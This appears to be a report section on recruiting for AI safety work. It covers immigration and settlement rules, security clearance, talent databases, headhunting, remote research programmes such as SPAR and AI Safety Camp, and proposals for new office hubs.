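A candidate considering a move to London may care more about permanent residence than about the visa fee. The Home Office plans to replace the usual five-year wait for permanent residence, or settlement, with one that depends largely on salary. According to *How earned settlement will affect UK research* (Salmon, 2026), people who earn more than £125,000, or belong to a "highest talent group" that the government has yet to define, could settle after three years. Those who earn at least £50,271 in three of the previous five years could settle after five years. Most other skilled workers would have to wait ten years.

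GovAI's hiring specialist would therefore wait five years, while a junior researcher on £45,000 would wait ten. At current rates, the extra five years would cost the junior researcher £5,175 in health surcharges alone, and they would still need a sponsor or another visa during that time. The government intends to apply the change to people already in the UK, which could make future applicants doubt that the rules will stay the same after they arrive.

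The government has softened one part of the plan, so a partner who arrives with the main applicant will still be able to settle at the same time if they meet the other requirements. Under the original proposals, a Global Talent holder might have settled after three years while their partner waited ten or more.

Sponsored workers who lose their jobs usually have 60 days to find another sponsor, which is less time than many AI safety hiring rounds take. The government plans to give the most highly skilled workers up to six months, starting in 2027, but it hasn't defined who qualifies. If that depends on pay, staff at AI companies will benefit more than staff at charities, even though a charity may be more likely to run out of money.

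### Nationality and security rules at government bodies

#### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. It is part of the Civil Service, whose standard nationality rules allow it to hire British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and some Europeans, mainly those who have residence rights because they lived in the UK before Brexit. Under these rules, an Indian on a Global Talent visa is eligible, but an American on the same visa usually isn't.

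The institute can be more flexible. In adverts from 2025, it said it might be able to offer roles to applicants of any nationality, and encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet the standard rules. This doesn't guarantee an exception, but an American who read only the general Civil Service rules could wrongly decide not to apply.

Security checks can be harder to get around. According to the same adverts, new staff had to pass a basic check of their identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. The institute also strongly preferred people who could get Counter-Terrorist Check clearance, and some roles needed a higher level. Vetting officials need enough records to check, so they usually expect a period of recent UK residence:

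| Clearance | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorist Check | 3 years |
| Security Check | 5 years |
| Developed Vetting | 10 years |

These periods are guidelines, and officials can sometimes accept shorter ones. But someone who arrives in January 2027 might not meet the usual standard for a Counter-Terrorist Check until January 2030, or for a Security Check until 2032. A British citizen who has spent the past decade in California may have the same problem, even though they don't need a visa.

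Strict checks make sense for the institute's staff who need access to secret information about weapons or cyberattacks, but less sense for someone who studies public models or runs events. Because the institute prefers clearance but doesn't require it for every role, it can hire some people who couldn't do its most sensitive work, though they can't easily move between teams.

#### The EU AI Office

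The European AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Its staff work for the European Commission, which generally requires temporary and contract staff to be EU citizens, though it can authorise exceptions. Candidates must also know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory knowledge of a second.

Living in Europe doesn't satisfy the citizenship rule. A Canadian who has worked in Brussels for ten years is normally ineligible, while a French citizen who has never lived there can apply and needs no visa if they get the job. British citizens have been ineligible since the UK left the EU, unless they also hold EU citizenship. Irish citizens can work for both the AI Office and the AI Security Institute without a visa, though the Institute may require security clearance.

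This helps explain why leaders of AI safety organisations told Barnes that European citizens who know the field are hard to recruit. Getting an American a visa wouldn't help an organisation that needs someone who could later work inside the AI Office. The organisation would have to find more Europeans, or help Europeans it already knows learn about AI safety. US federal agencies have a similar restriction and mostly hire American citizens, so a green card usually wouldn't get a foreigner a staff job there.

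### Canada and Singapore

Canada and Singapore have quick routes for employers that want to hire from abroad. The terms below are those that applied in 2025.

| | Canada's Global Talent Stream | Singapore's Employment Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Official target | About two weeks for the employer's application and two for the work permit | About ten working days |
| Main government charges | C$1,240 | S$330 |
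| Main condition | A job on a list of technical occupations, or a referral for someone with rare skills | A salary of at least S$5,600 a month and enough points |
| Can a candidate move without an employer? | Yes, by applying for permanent residence | Only on special passes, mostly for very high earners |

Canada's Global Talent Stream includes software engineers and data scientists on its occupation list, but a policy researcher may have to use a slower route. Canada also lets skilled people apply for permanent residence without a job offer, but it first ranks candidates by age, education, language and experience, and invites only some of them to apply. It aims to decide most of these applications within six months.

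Singapore's work visa rules are unusually convenient for an organisation the size of a typical AI safety nonprofit. Candidates get points for salary, qualifications and other factors, and usually need 40. They automatically get 20 if the employer has fewer than 25 professional staff, so a small nonprofit's candidate can pass with a good degree and a salary that is reasonable for the sector. Employers with fewer than ten staff also don't have to advertise the job to local people first.

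Canada and Singapore both have some AI safety work. Montreal has Mila, a large AI research institute, and LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop safer AI systems. Both countries have a government AI safety institute, and Singapore also has a few smaller groups. Still, only a few of the public-sector jobs in the 2023–2026 job-board data were in Singapore.

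### Does easier entry help if there are few employers?

The number of suitable jobs in a country can matter more than the visa, as an invented example shows. Suppose a candidate applies for all of them and has a 3% chance of an offer each time. With *n* jobs, the chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.97^*n*. Multiplying this by the chance of getting a visa in time gives the chance of being able to take a job there.

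| Country | Suitable jobs | Chance of an offer | Chance of a visa in time | Chance of starting a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 50 | 78% | 30% | 23% |
| UK | 15 | 37% | 90% | 33% |
| Canada | 5 | 14% | 95% | 13% |

The UK leads because it offers both a fair number of jobs and a good chance of a visa. Guaranteeing everyone a Canadian visa would raise the candidate's chance in Canada by less than one percentage point, while doubling the number of Canadian jobs to ten would raise it to 25%. If the candidate applied mainly to US research nonprofits and had a 60% chance of a visa, the US would lead with a 47% chance.

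The calculation treats each job application as independent and ignores jobs the candidate could do from home. Remote work makes it more useful to move to a country that is easy to enter. An American organisation could employ someone in Toronto through an employer of record, and their working hours would overlap with those of US colleagues. FAR.AI's remote engineering jobs could work this way. The candidate would still need a Canadian immigration status that permits the work, which is simplest for permanent residents.

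There is some evidence that skilled workers in the US want the option of working in Canada. In July 2023, Canada offered work permits to up to 10,000 H-1B holders without requiring a Canadian job offer, and it received enough applications to close the scheme within two days. But applying was much easier than moving, and some people probably wanted a permit only in case they lost their American job.

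Easy immigration could also attract employers, but an organisation choosing where to open an office needs experienced managers and useful organisations nearby as well as visas. London already has such managers and organisations, so another office there can hire both foreigners who move and people who have left nearby organisations. An office in Singapore might bring in its first few researchers faster, but then struggle to find someone local to supervise them.

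## What has been tried to reach people outside the pool?

AI safety organisations have tried to reach more people through shared candidate databases, headhunting and remote research programmes. Some people have found jobs this way, but the organisations running these efforts usually count their own successes and can't be sure who would have found a job anyway. Some people also overcome one barrier and are then stopped by another. Someone can train remotely from almost any country, for example, and then find that the employers interested in them want staff in Berkeley or London.

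### Sharing assessments between employers

Employers and fellowships learn a lot about people they don't hire, but other employers rarely see their assessments. Sharing them would make hiring depend less on personal networks, because an employer could rely on someone else's knowledge of a stranger's work.

One proposal from MATS's 2025 interviews is for mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow that the fellow could show to any employer. It would cover research taste (the ability to choose promising questions), speed, communication and independence. MATS mentors already rate fellows on four qualities, but according to MATS a single score explains 60–70% of the variation in these ratings. Mentors who like a fellow's work seem to rate everything about it highly. An employer may therefore learn little more from a detailed form than from one number. That number could still be useful.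 Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, so an employer would know that a 9 was unusual.

High Impact Professionals, a nonprofit that helps experienced people change career, runs a shared list of rejected finalists. An employer sends its finalists a private link, which they can use to add themselves to the nonprofit's directory as "top candidates". This takes almost no staff time, and some employers put the link in their rejection emails. By September 2025, the list had more than 200 people from over 40 organisations (Friedrich, 2025, *More Sharing of Top Candidates*). Friedrich, who works at the nonprofit, had not yet heard of anyone getting a job through it, but most of the candidates had joined only that year, and news of a hire can take months or years to arrive. In its summary of 2025, High Impact Professionals reported early evidence of later hires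 and fellowships. Its full directory had grown to more than 4,500 people, but it covers many causes besides AI safety.

Candidates' details are also scattered across many separate lists. *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from* (gergo, 2024) names at least eight organisations with their own databases or pools of applicants. Singh (2026) wrote in *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* that recruiting for a programme called Frame meant finding a contact at another organisation, asking for its list, searching a spreadsheet by hand and copying out the suitable names. Those candidates then had to apply to Frame and answer many of the same questions again.

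Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety work, is building a shared database called Talent Commons to solve this problem. In 2026 it was testing the database with several US organisations that also train people for the field. Candidates are included only if they consent, and they can see their full profile, add to it or leave the database. Kairos also hopes to use it to let people apply to several research programmes with a single application. This could save applicants a lot of time, since one application to MATS has taken 22 hours.

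#### The risk of a new gatekeeper

Kairos wants Talent Commons to become the usual place where employers look for candidates. If it succeeds, people who aren't in it may be harder to notice than they are now. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a jobseeker who had applied for about 25 jobs wanted employers to use shared databases to avoid public hiring rounds, and guessed that starting from a shortlist might fill 80% of jobs faster. Applicants would waste less time, but a hiring round limited to people in a database is closed to everyone else, even if the database is large.

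A list of finalists also mostly helps people whom some employer has already noticed, so it misses a career changer whose CV never gets past the first 30-second read. Sharing opinions can spread mistakes too, because one mentor's poor judgement could put off several employers. Letting candidates see their profiles reduces this danger. Employers can avoid much of the gatekeeping problem by inviting people from the database to apply to an open round.

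### Headhunting and career advice

80,000 Hours searches for candidates on behalf of employers. A hiring manager explains what they need, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 people, and a headhunter refines the list. De Santis, who works there, says the service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it ran 187 searches for 79 organisations. Hiring managers contacted the suggested candidates more than 2,000 times, about 11 times per search.

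80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, an advert for someone to improve the database, estimates that the person eventually hired is on the organisation's list in one search out of six. Roughly half of the people hired were never in the database, rising to nearly two-thirds in the highest-priority searches. This means the headhunters listed only about a third of the hires who were in the database. Even if the database included everyone, the person hired would be on the list in only about one search in three, unless the headhunters also became better at recognising suitable people.

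The one-in-six figure probably overstates how much headhunting widens the hiring pool, because some people on the lists would have applied anyway or already knew the employer. Open adverts may reach more people. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 attributes around 181 new placements to its job board, based on a survey of 91 organisations. The headhunting and job board totals may cover different periods and kinds of job, so they don't show that adverts are better value.

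Headhunting is also expensive. 80,000 Hours offered £84,000 to £109,000 a year for a headhunter in London, though one headhunter can work for many employers. Small nonprofits can share the cost of recruiting in other ways. Impact Ops, which provides operational support to nonprofits, was hiring a recruiter in 2026 to design hiring processes and look for candidates for AI safety and governance organisations, according to Impactpool.

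Junior candidates get less of this help. The nonprofit Kairos wrote in its *Head of Talent Operations* advert that nobody was headhunting for people early in their careers. It wanted someone to match alumni of its programmes with jobs, so that good matches would no longer depend on an employer thinking to ask one of its directors. The same advert offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate, so Kairos still relied on personal networks for its own hiring.

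Career advisers work with the candidate instead of the employer. Successif offers coaching, training, networking and introductions to suitable jobs. Successif says its advisers have held more than 400 sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals, but these figures don't show how many people found work. High Impact Professionals estimates that it supported more than 50 career changes in 2025, across all causes, with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff and a large group of volunteers. It also removed some changes it had counted earlier because they never happened.

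Advice can help newcomers explain their experience in terms AI safety employers understand. But if employers still fill the same number of places from the same networks, advice may mostly change which newcomers get the few that remain.

### Paid trials and contract work

A paid trial lets a stranger show what they can do without a well-known referee. Some employers suggested four-week trials to MATS, but these are still a proposal. Only about three such trials fit into a three-month fellowship place, so screening four or five times as many people would also mean supervising each person less. Someone with a permanent job may be unable to take four weeks off for a trial that might not lead to anything.

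Employers already use shorter trials. Kairos pays candidates for a trial of three to four days near the end of its hiring process. 80,000 Hours holds a multi-day assessment, preferably in person, but pays for it only if the candidate's location and right to work allow. A foreign candidate can therefore overcome a lack of connections and still face visa restrictions before receiving an offer. Doing the trial from home would avoid travel and may make payment easier.

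Small pieces of outside work can serve the same purpose. According to *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025), Apart Research, which runs weekend research competitions called hackathons, has arranged for outsiders to create hundreds of tasks for METR while helping it find people to hire. Apart Research says an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics joined METR's technical staff largely because he took part in a joint hackathon in March 2024.

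Paid contracts could give experts from other fields a similar chance. An employer might pay a public health official to spend a week reviewing its plans for an AI emergency, and learn more about their judgement than it would from a CV. But if it offers the contract only to people its staff already know, it won't reach anyone new.

### Remote research programmes

Remote programmes let people train wherever they live, and many give participants a mentor who can later recommend them. The three below differ greatly in size and in how they measure success.

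| Programme | Format | Participants | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Three months, part-time, with a mentor | 309 in autumn 2025, and over 500 expected in a later round | About 80 people in full-time AI safety jobs, across all Kairos programmes |
| AI Safety Camp | About three months, part-time, in teams | From 32 in the fourth edition to 130 in the ninth | 8 of 101 people tracked plausibly became researchers because of it |
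| Apart Research | A weekend hackathon, with longer projects for the most promising people | Over 5,000 in hackathons and 105 fellows | 30 placements at more than 20 organisations |

#### SPAR

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches aspiring researchers with experienced mentors. Its autumn 2025 participants came from 55 countries, according to Kairos, which runs it. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, up from 80.

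Demand for SPAR has grown much faster than its number of places. A later round in 2026 received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. If SPAR accepts 500 people, about 8% of applicants will get in. Kairos thought many of the extra applications were weaker, but that the number of strong ones had also risen. SPAR may therefore still reject most of the people it was meant to reach, even though they could take part from home.

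Kairos had an AI agent search for former participants' later jobs, then checked each match by hand. It found about 80 people in full-time roles at organisations it considered committed to AI safety, which is at most about 8% of the more than 1,000 people it has trained. The true share may be higher, because the search could have missed people and many participants are students or finished recently. Kairos believes its programmes caused a large share of these career changes, partly because many of the people had taken part in no other AI safety programme. Some of them might have found another way into the field if SPAR had rejected them.

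#### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is aimed at new researchers outside the Bay Area and London. Its 2026 edition was online, with 27 projects and about ten hours of work a week, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*.

The camp has been assessed more carefully than most programmes. In 2024, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research looked up 101 people from three earlier online editions. Of these, 21 had published no AI research before the camp but had published some since, not counting their camp projects. After excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, Holton and Yagudin counted eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

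Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every edition of the camp. Four of the 24 who replied said it had been pivotal in getting them to start safety research. That is 17% of respondents, but only 1.6% of all 249 participants if the camp was pivotal for nobody else. Holton and Yagudin settled on 5–10% as the most reasonable estimate.

With 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. The higher budget includes payments to participants, which help people who couldn't otherwise afford to take part. Holton and Yagudin put the likely cost per new researcher at $12,000 to $30,000. The grants they examined for people learning AI safety skills averaged $53,000 a year.

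The camp's organisers commissioned this assessment and commented on it before publication, and Arb's two directors had attended the camp. The assessment measured whether people later published, not whether an employer hired them or whether their research was good. The organisers list dozens of later jobs, including four at Apollo Research and two at Redwood Research, but don't claim the camp caused them all.

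#### Apart Research

Apart Research uses hackathons to find people by their work. Anyone can take part without submitting a CV, and Apart invites the most promising participants to spend four to six weeks developing a research proposal. Some then join a fellowship of four to six months. The format suits people with jobs because the first stage takes only a weekend. Apart estimated that 30–40% of its hackathon participants were mid-career technical workers.

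An Apart hackathon for 300 people costs about $12,500, or roughly $42 per person. The middle stage costs about $1,000 per person and the fellowship about $5,000, excluding donated computing. By November 2025, Apart had run 45 hackathons, supported 45 people through the middle stage and taken 105 fellows. At those prices, the total would be about $1.1 million, or $38,000 for each of the 30 known placements. This estimate is rough because earlier rounds may have cost a different amount and Apart knows of other career changes it hasn't counted. The money also paid for research, including 22 peer-reviewed publications.

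Apart's figures come from an appeal for donations, and Apart has not estimated how many of the 30 people it placed would have found similar jobs anyway. Its figure of $38,000 per placement is therefore not comparable with AI Safety Camp's $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

### From remote training to jobs in an office

The next step after a remote programme is often in person, as at MATS. GovAI's three-month fellowship hosts 60 to 70 people at a time in its London and Washington offices. GovAI's *Talent Program Manager* gives an acceptance rate of around 0.5%, which implies about 13,000 applications per cohort.

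Even Kairos considers short in-person workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already learned about AI safety to work on it full-time. It expected to run six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. One of its workshop series takes place in Oxford, Boston and Berkeley. Under the current US entry restrictions, a Nigerian who did well in SPAR generally can't get a visitor visa to attend in Boston or Berkeley.

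Programmes in other countries can provide some of this contact. AI Safety South Africa, for example, ran a research fellowship with the University of Cape Town and other partners, described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The fellowship lets people build a local network, but they still need an employer that will hire them where they live or help them move. Remote training is therefore most useful alongside remote jobs. FAR.AI has remote jobs, and Kairos itself is a remote-first employer.

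### Shared offices in new cities

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes opening shared offices in cities that have many technology workers but no centre for AI safety. Its examples are Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal. These offices could house new organisations, independent researchers and people who work remotely for employers elsewhere, and could also host events and student groups.

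The main argument for new hubs is that mid-career professionals often can't move to an existing one, however worried they are about AI. A local office would let them meet people in the field and perhaps find or start a job without leaving their city. Another argument is that new hubs would reduce groupthink, since Britain and the Bay Area have developed different priorities.

The proposal lists four objections. A good office takes a long time to set up, and the people who could do it may have other valuable work to do. A city may have too few AI safety workers to fill an office, and their number stays small because there is no office. Offices are expensive. Spreading people out could lose the benefits of having them together.

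Remote employees could help fill an office that has too few users. An office with 20 desks at $600 a month each and a manager on $120,000 would cost $264,000 a year. That is $13,200 per person if every desk is full, but $52,800 if only five people use it. For its database job, 80,000 Hours would pay someone working remotely elsewhere in the US $43,000 to $49,000 less than someone in San Francisco. At that difference, about six remote employees would save their employers enough to cover the whole office, but this would help the office's budget only if the employers paid for the desks.

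The office could also start smaller, with a few rented desks in an ordinary shared building and no full-time manager. This would take less of a founder's time and show whether enough people wanted to come. One reader of the proposal thought Boston should have had a hub long ago, while Seattle should wait until it had more momentum. Kairos now offers its staff office space in Boston as well as in the Bay Area and London.

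The harm from spreading researchers across more cities is harder to measure, because the evidence on city-wide clusters is weak. A new office seems least likely to do harm if it attracts people who would never have moved to an existing hub, or if it houses a whole team. It could do more harm if it draws a junior researcher away from colleagues in London.

A new American hub would do little for people who can't work in the US because of immigration law. An office in Montreal could help with both location and visas, because Canada admits many skilled workers quickly. Workers would still need an employer willing to hire them in Canada.

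### Getting round visa problems

Employers can avoid some US visa problems by opening an office in another country. Apollo Research lets candidates choose between London and San Francisco, but it opened the American office second, so it didn't go abroad to escape US rules. MATS also has places in London, but says fellows have typically chosen the city to be near their mentors. A second office needs managers and enough work to keep several people busy, so it is an expensive way to employ one researcher.

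Some employers can avoid opening an office by letting the people they hire choose where to work. 80,000 Hours offered its database job in London, the Bay Area or remotely, with visa sponsorship for the UK and US. It warned that a US visa application might fail. In that case, a candidate might still be able to take the job in London or do it remotely.

A new employee can also start in their own country and move when the visa arrives. FAR.AI employs people abroad through an employer of record, and Apollo allows extra flexibility while staff relocate. Suppose an AI company hires a researcher in India in December 2026 and wins the H-1B lottery the following spring. The researcher would wait ten months to move, and an employer of record charging $600 a month would cost $6,000 over that time. If the company lost in 2027 and won in 2028, the wait would be 22 months and the fees would be $13,200.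 Both sums are small compared with the salary, and the researcher would be working for the company in the meantime.

This arrangement works best for an experienced person with a clear project, who needs less help from nearby colleagues. Both sides need to agree what happens if the visa never comes. An employer willing to make the job permanently remote risks much less.

An immigration lawyer can work out which of these options a candidate needs. Kairos says it may be able to sponsor US visas, especially the O-1A, the O-1 category for science and business. Apollo pays visa fees, but a small nonprofit may first need advice on which visa to apply for. Several nonprofits could share a lawyer, who could also check whether each one is exempt from the H-1B cap. A nonprofit that learned it was exempt before advertising a job could tell foreign applicants they wouldn't have to enter the lottery.
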